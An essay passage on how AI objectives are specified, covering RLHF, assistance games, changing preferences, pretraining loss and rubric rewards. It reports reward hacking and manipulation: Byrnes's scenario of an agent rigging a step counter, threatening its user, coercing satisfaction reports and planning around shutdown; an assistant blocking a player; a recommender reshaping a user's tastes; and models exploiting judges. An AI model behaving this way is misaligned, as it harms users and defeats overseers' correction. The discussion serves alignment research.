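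This removes the need to write a reward function by hand. DeepMind wrote that it also removes the need for a human to specify a goal in advance, but the formula makes substantial assumptions about people. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to a third answer, C, the gaps add up to about 1.69, so the formula predicts that 84% will prefer A to C, whether or not anybody has compared them. The gap also measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If A is the same as B except for one corrected spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose A, and the gap will be very large.

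Comparisons also don't distinguish indecision from indifference. If the patient who cannot decide about her leg has to choose repeatedly between amputation and no amputation, she may pick each about half the time. The formula then gives both options the same score, as it would if she were indifferent.

Raters may also judge an answer before its effects are known, or be misled by an answer that only looks good. Because the reward model is a proxy, optimising against it for too long can make answers worse, as Gao and colleagues found.

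### Machines that stay uncertain

An assistance game models the person and the machine as two players who share a reward function that only the person knows, whereas RLHF treats the person as an outside source of scores. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function, updates these probabilities as the person acts, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Researchers introduced the idea in the mid-2010s, sometimes calling it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

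A small calculation shows why such a machine would let a person stop it. Suppose a care robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the patient and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Carrying it out at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan first and the patient stops it whenever it would harm her, the expected value is 7. Asking is still better than acting at once if her error rate is below about 46%.

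But if the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, asking could only lose value, because she might stop a good plan by mistake. Whether the robot defers therefore depends on its uncertainty. If the designers left her real objective off the list of possibilities, the robot could become certain of a wrong one and stop asking.

Until recently, assistance games had been solved only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, where the assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early actions were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead uses one part of its network to predict which block belongs in each place and another to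 predict what the player will do next. A search procedure then uses both predictions to choose an action.

In a study, human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which would have required people to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

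The study shows that a machine can act usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of goals it should pursue. The scoring rule was fixed, however, with a point gained for each block that matched the player's plan and a point lost for each wrong one. The assistant was uncertain only about which plan the player had. To train chatbots in a similar way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed each task. Someone would then have to decide what counts as completing a task such as "comfort me".

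Small changes to the reward can also undo the benefits. In one experiment, the team tried to help the standard algorithm by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the player from acting so that it can do the work itself.

Even a perfectly specified assistance game is hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with many rounds. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Both then learn how much reward they earned. The paper gives efficient algorithms that eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible reward, or about 63%. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger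 share unless a widely believed conjecture about computational hardness is false. This is a worst-case limit, so easier games may allow much better results.

### Misreading a teacher

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may choose her actions to teach it. If the grass is allowed, she might walk on it deliberately to show the robot that it is. A robot that expects this will draw a stronger conclusion when she takes the pavement, inferring that the grass must be forbidden because she would otherwise have used it. But if she was just walking to her destination, the robot may now be certain of something false. A robot that expected no teaching would have given only a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden.

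Milli and Dragan proved that, when a robot and a person share a reward, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. They then tested both assumptions on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which were safe and some of which lost them points. The robot had to guess from their moves which colours were safe. In one condition, participants were concerned only with their own score. In the other, they also earned a bonus for how well another person did after watching them.

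As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did badly with people who were not teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the other robot even with people who were trying to teach. The teaching model described only 70% of these people better than the ordinary model did, but simulations suggested that this explained only part of the shortfall. Milli and Dragan also showed that a model can become better at predicting people's behaviour but worse for inferring their goals. This can happen if its predictions improve mostly for actions that have only one plausible explanation and get worse for ambiguous ones.

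*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defends robots that expect people to teach them. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the person's shape allows only one next move, while the other shape allows that move and one more. If a robot that expects no teaching gives her shape a probability of b, her move raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.3, the probability reaches only 0.46, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape, and she can do nothing to prevent it. A robot that expects teaching would reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have made the move that only that shape allows.

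Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is easier to steer even when its model of the person is inaccurate. This is consistent with the 2019 results, which measured how often a robot guessed correctly from people's demonstrations. To steer the robot, the person must know which signals it will recognise, and otherwise may send the wrong one. A robot that could ask the person which shape she wanted would avoid both problems.

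### When people disagree

When people have different objectives, their comparisons can favour an answer that is worse on average. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer B to A by 5. Most comparisons favour A, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it about 0.41 higher than B. But choosing A instead of B changes the average benefit by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, so B is better on average. The comparisons don't show this because each person supplies one choice, however strong their preference.

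*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) calls the unrecorded differences between raters "hidden context". It proves that ordinary reward modelling combines such raters' choices much as a voting rule called the Borda count does, ranking each option by how often it beats the others. The order of two options can therefore depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If the data compare only A and B, A comes first because 60% of raters prefer it. Adding C, which no rater ranks first, puts B ahead, because B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, while A beats each of the others 60% of the time.

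One way to handle disagreement between people is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal that people disagree, and a developer might then avoid answers that some people would hate. The developer must still decide whether to favor the answer most people prefer or the one with the greatest average benefit. Using the average also requires a common scale for different people's feelings, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether one exists. A chatbot's designers make this choice even if they never discuss it, because the training formula has to combine people's judgments somehow.

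### When the system can change what people want

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that allow a person's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to the assistant. They prove that if preferences can respond to the assistant, there are basic limits on how well it can learn to help. Yet advice, news and conversation all affect what people want.

Suppose an app shows a user one item in each of ten sessions. At first she values a serious news item at 5 points and a gossip item at 2. After three sessions of gossip her tastes change, and she values gossip at 8 and news at 1. If each session is scored by her tastes at the time, ten sessions of news earn 50 points and ten sessions of gossip earn 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62. A system that maximises this total will show her gossip and change her tastes. By her original tastes, the ten sessions of gossip are worth only 20 points,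 against 50 for news, but by her later tastes they are worth 80, against 10 for news.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) argues that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward this kind of influence without anyone intending it. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Planning less far ahead sometimes helps. In this example, news earns more reward whenever the system plans for fewer than six sessions. But a short planning horizon would prevent a health assistant from recommending anything unpleasant whose benefits come later.

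Another option is to use the preferences a person would have had without the system. This could work for the news reader, who would presumably have kept her old tastes. It fails for the dialysis patient, who would have died without treatment and so would have no preferences. Someone still has to judge which changes in preferences are legitimate.

### Letting feedback choose the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They object that in RLHF an expert usually judges an action before anyone has seen its effects, so the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting what they experienced. Someone's report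 of how a cake tasted is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

There are too many such signals to maximise them all, so Silver and Sutton suggest using the user's goal and feedback to choose among them. If a user types "improve my fitness", a network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into one reward. The agent learns from that reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction are used to gradually adjust the network's weights. A little human feedback could guide a lot of learning this way. The weights can change, but the signals, the form of the network and the use of satisfaction as the final test are fixed from the start.

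Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a powerful agent would exploit any reward of this kind. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless she exercises. If satisfaction reports are part of the reward, it could force her to give good ones. Silver has suggested in a podcast that an agent which noticed people's distress would change its behaviour, but Byrnes answers that it might instead stop them from showing it. He also argues that adjusting the weights on a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

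Developers can switch off an agent that misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes accepts that this works for now, but expects it to fail once agents can plan around being switched off. The argument concerns future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, unlike current chatbots, which Byrnes says get most of theirs from human text.

The objection is more serious for more capable agents. A fitness app that can only send messages might settle on a poor combination of signals, and feedback could then correct it. The claim that every combination is dangerous rests on examples, not a proof, but Silver and Sutton offer no reason to think that a much more capable agent would not tamper with the feedback. In an assistance game, by contrast, a satisfaction report is evidence about the reward, not the reward itself. Forcing the user to press "satisfied" would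 gain the agent nothing, provided that the model of human behaviour its designers supplied treats a forced report as worthless evidence.

### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing for a machine to learn, however accurately it learns them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. People often work out what they prefer from their values and reasons, and some of those values can't be measured on a common scale. The paper also argues that rationality doesn't require people to behave as if they were maximising a single utility. It proposes that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards.

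A defender of Russell's approach can answer that preferences, broadly understood, include anything a person cares about, such as fairness and keeping promises. On this view, the criticism applies to crude evidence such as clicks and quick ratings, and the remedy is to ask people after they have had information and time to think. This is a good answer when reflection would lead someone to a definite view, but it doesn't help the patient who has thought carefully about her leg and still cannot rank the options.

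A professional standard can tell a doctor to explain the options to the patient and leave the decision to her, so no one has to assign a numerical value to her leg. But people may fail to negotiate a standard where their interests conflict, as they do over a hospital's budget, and they will judge a proposed standard partly by whether they like its results. Training a system to follow the standard would also require a way to score how well it had explained the options.

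## Predicting text as the objective, with the task given in words

Engineers can train a system to explain a patient's options without scoring its explanations. They collect a vast amount of text, some of it written by doctors explaining options to patients, and train a network to predict what comes next. Modern chatbots all begin this way. The objective is exact and fixed before training starts, but it is not specific to medicine or conversation.

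### What a language model minimises

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is zero if the model was certain of the right token and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average over a text is the cross-entropy:

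cross-entropy = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + … + log pₙ]

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second given the first, and so on. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the model assigned "chocolate" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. It would have been 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, and 3 bits at 0.125.

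Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits. An average of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, so 2 bits becomes about 1.39, and call the resulting average the log-perplexity.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so a model minimizes it by giving every token its true probability, whether or not the text is good. Suppose that 70% of replies to a certain question on health forums are dismissive and 30% are careful, and treat each reply as a single token. A model that predicts these shares has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that gives careful replies a probability of 90% has a loss of 2.37 bits. Training would push the second model towards the first, although most patients would prefer the second.

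### How prediction got round the missing score

Lipton could not find a number such that maximising it would amount to good conversation, and cross-entropy is not such a number either. Predicting text still works because the people who wrote the text already had goals. A doctor writing to a patient about a bad scan decides how much to say at once and how much hope to offer, without writing down how to weigh honesty against comfort. A model that predicts thousands of such letters well has to reproduce the results of those decisions.

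People also learn by copying. In his interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out from first principles how to make the bait, find the seal and process the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders and may not know the purpose of every step.

Forums contain trolls and quacks as well as good doctors, but the text that comes before a reply can steer the model towards the behaviour a user wants. Dismissive replies might make up 70% of what follows a bare question, but far less of what follows the words "Our most patient doctor answers:". A user can therefore state the task in a prompt, the text given to the model when it runs, long after training on the objective has ended.

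In an early demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) produced a rough summary of an article when its developers added "TL;DR:" to the end, because on the web a summary often follows those letters. GPT-3 (2020), about a hundred times larger, could attempt many tasks from a description and a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. But a model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Developers therefore added training on demonstrations and human comparisons of outputs, and later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a unit test or proof checker, computes the reward.

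Training for current models still starts with prediction, in a stage called pretraining. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the field's many other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

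Engineers also choose the training text, and this choice matters as much as the choice of label did in the hospital software. A model trained on more code will become better at code, and Raschka mentions that laboratories are still working out how much code to include.

### Sutton's objection

Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, thinks prediction is the wrong foundation. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. Patel suggested that a language model has one, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this is "not a substantive goal", because the model's predictions don't influence the tokens or anything else in the world.

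In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's predictions don't affect what input it receives next. In reinforcement learning, a model might write a program, run it, and get a reward if the tests pass. Its tokens are then actions that affect both its next input and its reward.

Sutton also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In the forum example, the loss does treat whichever reply somebody wrote as correct. He concluded that pretraining cannot even give a model prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth, and a pure predictor has no truth to check its replies against.

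This was a reply to Patel's suggestion that imitation can train a model until some of its answers are right, and that learning from experience can take over from there. Simple arithmetic supports Patel. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries. If a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a network that picks tokens at random has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of finding it, and will almost certainly never earn a reward. A pretrained model that is right one time in a hundred has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Pretraining doesn't need a definition of the right answer, but it makes reinforcement learning practical once someone supplies one.

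Sutton's point about learning during use has held up better. He said that language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they do not change when events surprise them. Patel objected that a model can predict a user's response if asked, and that a model working on a math problem may notice its approach is failing and start again. Sutton accepted that the model would answer the question, but said it would not adjust if the answer turned out wrong.

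They were mostly talking about different things. A model can use surprising text while it is in the model's context, but if the model's parameters stay fixed, it doesn't carry what it learned into the next conversation. Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee has to find out what particular clients like, "as opposed to what average people like". Developers can collect users' ratings and train the next version on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but a rating shows what is right only if the goal is to please the user.

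Patel also noted that reinforcement learning on top of a language model had by then reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why it could not extend to other fields. Sutton made an exception for mathematics because finding a proof is a matter of computation, much like planning, and people can give a model that goal. But he said the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

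The exception has turned out to be wider than mathematics. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) describes how the reinforcement stage teaches models from Anthropic and other developers to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. For training, the important distinction seems to be whether anyone can score the work. Unit tests can score code quickly and with little effort. Helpfulness has no automatic check, so developers have to use judgements from people or another model.

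When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general agent, Sutton called it "arbitrary". He said the reward is winning for a chess program and may be nuts for a squirrel. Animals generally seek pleasure and avoid pain, and Sutton would add a reward for understanding more of the environment. This answer fits the reward hypothesis, which is about the form of goals, not their content, but it does not help someone write a reward for Lipton's doctor.

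Sutton does have a good answer to the related problem of delayed outcomes. Patel described a founder whose start-up might pay off only after ten years. In temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop, the agent learns to predict the final outcome and treats each change in the prediction as feedback. If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the increase immediately reinforces the capture. This works as long as everyone agrees what the final outcome should be, such as a won game or a profitable sale.

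Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those built on human text. He said that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily a mistake, but that it always has been in the history of AI, perhaps because researchers become attached to the approach. His prediction has not come true so far, since reinforcement learning has improved language models but has not made pretraining unnecessary.

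### Why lower loss does not mean greater usefulness

The loss is an average over tokens, so the token that matters most to the reader counts the same as any other. Suppose a 200-token reply includes one token that gives the dose of a drug. Raising the probability of the correct dose from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the reply's total loss by 3.2 bits. Raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers it by 3.6 bits, even though the reader would barely notice the improvement in wording.

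In practice, better prediction and greater ability have tended to go together. In a November 2026 essay, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models for the first time and proposed it as a shared measure for developers. Laboratories would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. This means the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to more than 45%. Over the course of this seemingly modest rise, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematics problems.

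Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity on text from OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the measure barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved greatly through later training.

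Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison of OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
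| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well. Most of the difference in their scores comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the less capable model. The scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet rose less, from 130 to 133 to 140, at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most.

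These figures also bear on the argument between Sutton and Patel. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no improvement in prediction, which supports Sutton's view that models learn something from reward that they don't learn from imitation. But the gain came from applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model, the approach Patel had defended.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The uncertainty in that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models. The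 result did not depend on whether the test text was code or ordinary web pages, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI's curve might only reflect more training on code.

Perplexity would also be a poor target. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kaplan warns that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

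### When the prompt leaves something out

When the user states the task in words, the developer doesn't have to define it before training, but the user's words may not define it fully. A manager who asks for a list of "top customers" may mean those who spend the most or those who order most often, so the model has to guess or ask.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt lacks information that the task needs. They started with tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair; and TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. They kept the tasks on which current models could succeed or at least make good progress. A language model then identified pieces of information in each prompt and removed one or two of them. Each piece could concern the goal, a constraint (such as a threshold), an input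 (such as which file to use) or the context (such as which team should receive a report).

The team classified each shortened task by how agents did on it over several attempts. Of the 285 tasks in the final set, agents always failed 121 without the missing information, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing on the other 70.

The team ran five models with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user. It had the original prompt but answered only questions about the missing information. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks on which each model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

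| Model | Full prompt | Information missing | Missing, but can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |

Most models recovered more than half of the loss by asking questions, but none regained its original score, even though the simulated user could supply all the missing information. Poor questions seem to be part of the reason. Another model reviewed the attempts in which agents had asked something and often found several questions combined into one.

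The models also differed in how often they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On the code repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a 79% success rate on those tasks while almost never asking, perhaps because an agent can often find clues in the existing code.

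Agents were more likely to notice a missing detail when the team removed it entirely than when the team replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". The vague phrases often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption.

Whether an agent should ask depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager means the customers who spend the most, and that the right list is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. Guessing is worth 6 on average, so asking is better if avoiding the interruption is worth less than 4 to her. Pu and colleagues varied how the prompt described the user's availability. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts and completed 65% of the steps that the benchmark checks. When they described the user as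 a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and completed 56%. The description changed how the agent traded accuracy against interruptions, even though it was given no numerical value for either.

All five models now have successors, so the percentages are probably out of date. A more lasting limitation is that Pu and colleagues created every gap by removing a correct answer that the simulated user still knew, and left out requests with several valid readings. The client of Simon's architect could not have answered every question at the start, because some requirements emerged only once there were plans to look at. With a client like that, an agent might learn more by showing a rough draft than by asking another question.

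## Scoring open-ended work with judges and rubrics

A prompt can state a task, but training a model on that task by reinforcement learning also takes a reward for each attempt. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply it. The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program compares each one with a known solution or runs it against unit tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The procedure then compares each answer with its group:

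advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The original method also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step some later versions leave out. The advantage replaces the return in the policy gradient, so training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

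This works without human judgement once somebody has supplied the solution or the tests. But a letter that breaks bad news to a patient has no solution to compare it with, and two excellent letters may not share a sentence. Much of what people ask of language models is like this. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of use is for open-ended tasks such as advice, brainstorming and creative writing.

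### From a checklist to a number

The simplest substitute for a check is a judge, which is a language model that reads an answer and gives it a mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. They began with about 20,000 medical questions that came with reference answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each question and reference answer, wrote an average of 7.5 criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the procedure combined the verdicts:

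reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

GRPO then trained the model on these scores, just as it would on unit test results. An automatic check is a special case of this formula, with one criterion and a program as the judge.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A is only "about 150 mEq over the first four hours", while Answer B sets out the calculation and recommends all 780.

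| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | no | steps only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says what the blood values indicate | 0.3 | no | no |
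| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | yes | no |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A scores 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. If the judge is strict about the fourth criterion, Answer B scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. If the judge is lenient and gives credit for the steps, Answer B scores 0.45, and training will favour the answer that could harm the patient.

Before anyone wrote the rubric, doctors might have disagreed about whether a terse, safe answer was better than a thorough one with a minor error. The criteria, weights and judge together turn a vague idea of quality into a fixed objective that ranks every pair of answers, as Bowling and colleagues' completeness condition requires. The people who wrote the reference answers decided what a good answer contains. GPT-4o turned parts of those answers into criteria and labeled each by importance. Gunjal and colleagues assigned the numerical weights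 by hand, and chose to make avoiding a pitfall count slightly less than meeting an essential criterion. GPT-4o-mini's judgments determined how the wording of each criterion applied to each answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten. This worked better overall than adding up the weights. The designers no longer have to choose weights, but the judge must still balance the criteria against each other, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives each one.

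### How much rubrics helped

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that 262 physicians produced HealthBench's 48,562 scoring criteria. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations.

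| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over a plain mark seems to come from the reference answer, since showing it to the judge helped nearly as much as a rubric did. In a further test, the score was 38.8% without the importance labels and 37.2% with them, so choosing the criteria may matter more than weighting them.

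HealthBench somewhat favors this method because it also scores answers with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit its preferences would have looked better than it was. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer test. Rubric training beat training on a plain score there by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The method seems to teach something beyond how to satisfy a checklist, but less than the 31% figure suggests.

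In the table, physicians' rubrics did no better than a model's, which helps developers because experts are slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also collect less encouraging evidence. On RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The models' rubrics tended to focus on format and length and miss requirements that users had not stated. Another study found that carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Model-written rubrics may have done better in Gunjal and colleagues' study because the model could see a good answer while writing them.

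### Judging is easier than producing

Rubrics alone don't explain how a model could improve without a better model or a person to teach it. For that, Motwani and colleagues rely on what they call the generation–verification gap. A language model, like a person, may recognise a better story than it can reliably write. They have a model write several answers and pick its favourite, and they define the gap as the average quality of the favourite minus the average quality of a single answer.

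With two answers, the gap is the product of two quantities:

gap = average difference in quality × the judge's skill above chance

Suppose two stories by the same model differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model, acting as judge, picks the better one 70% of the time, however large the difference. Its accuracy is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 above chance, so picking raises quality by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average. This gap disappears if all the stories become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the model's stories exploit the judge's errors so well that the judge prefers the worse ones. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small enough update improves the model whenever the gap is positive. The proof covers one update at a time, so it does not guarantee that the gap will stay positive.

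The experiment measured the gap with two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model wrote several stories and chose one by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2's judgments served as the measure of true quality. It judged the chosen story better than a single draw more than half the time, even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. Wei's "law" about easy checking starts from tasks where everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Here the evidence for quality is another model's opinion, so the experiment shows only that a small model's judgments agree with a stronger model's more often than chance.

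### A new criterion every hundred steps

Motwani and colleagues used Gunjal and colleagues' method to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write stories, scoring them against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off between 55% and 65% within a few hundred steps. The trained model also repeated phrases more often, and some of its stories contained stray characters and non-English words. Gao and colleagues measured the same over-optimisation with reward models.

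Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL, changes two things, starting with the score. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, and the model cannot push all its scores to the maximum.

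The other change is that the criteria arrive one at a time. Training starts with whether the story follows the prompt. A new criterion joins every 100 steps until there are 13, with originality last. The newest criterion always carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. When the third criterion arrives, the weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A story that beats six rivals on the new criterion, three on the second and two on the first earns:

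½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 2/7 ≈ 0.61

Its advantage is 0.11. By the time the last criterion joins, each of the twelve older ones has a weight of only 1/24.

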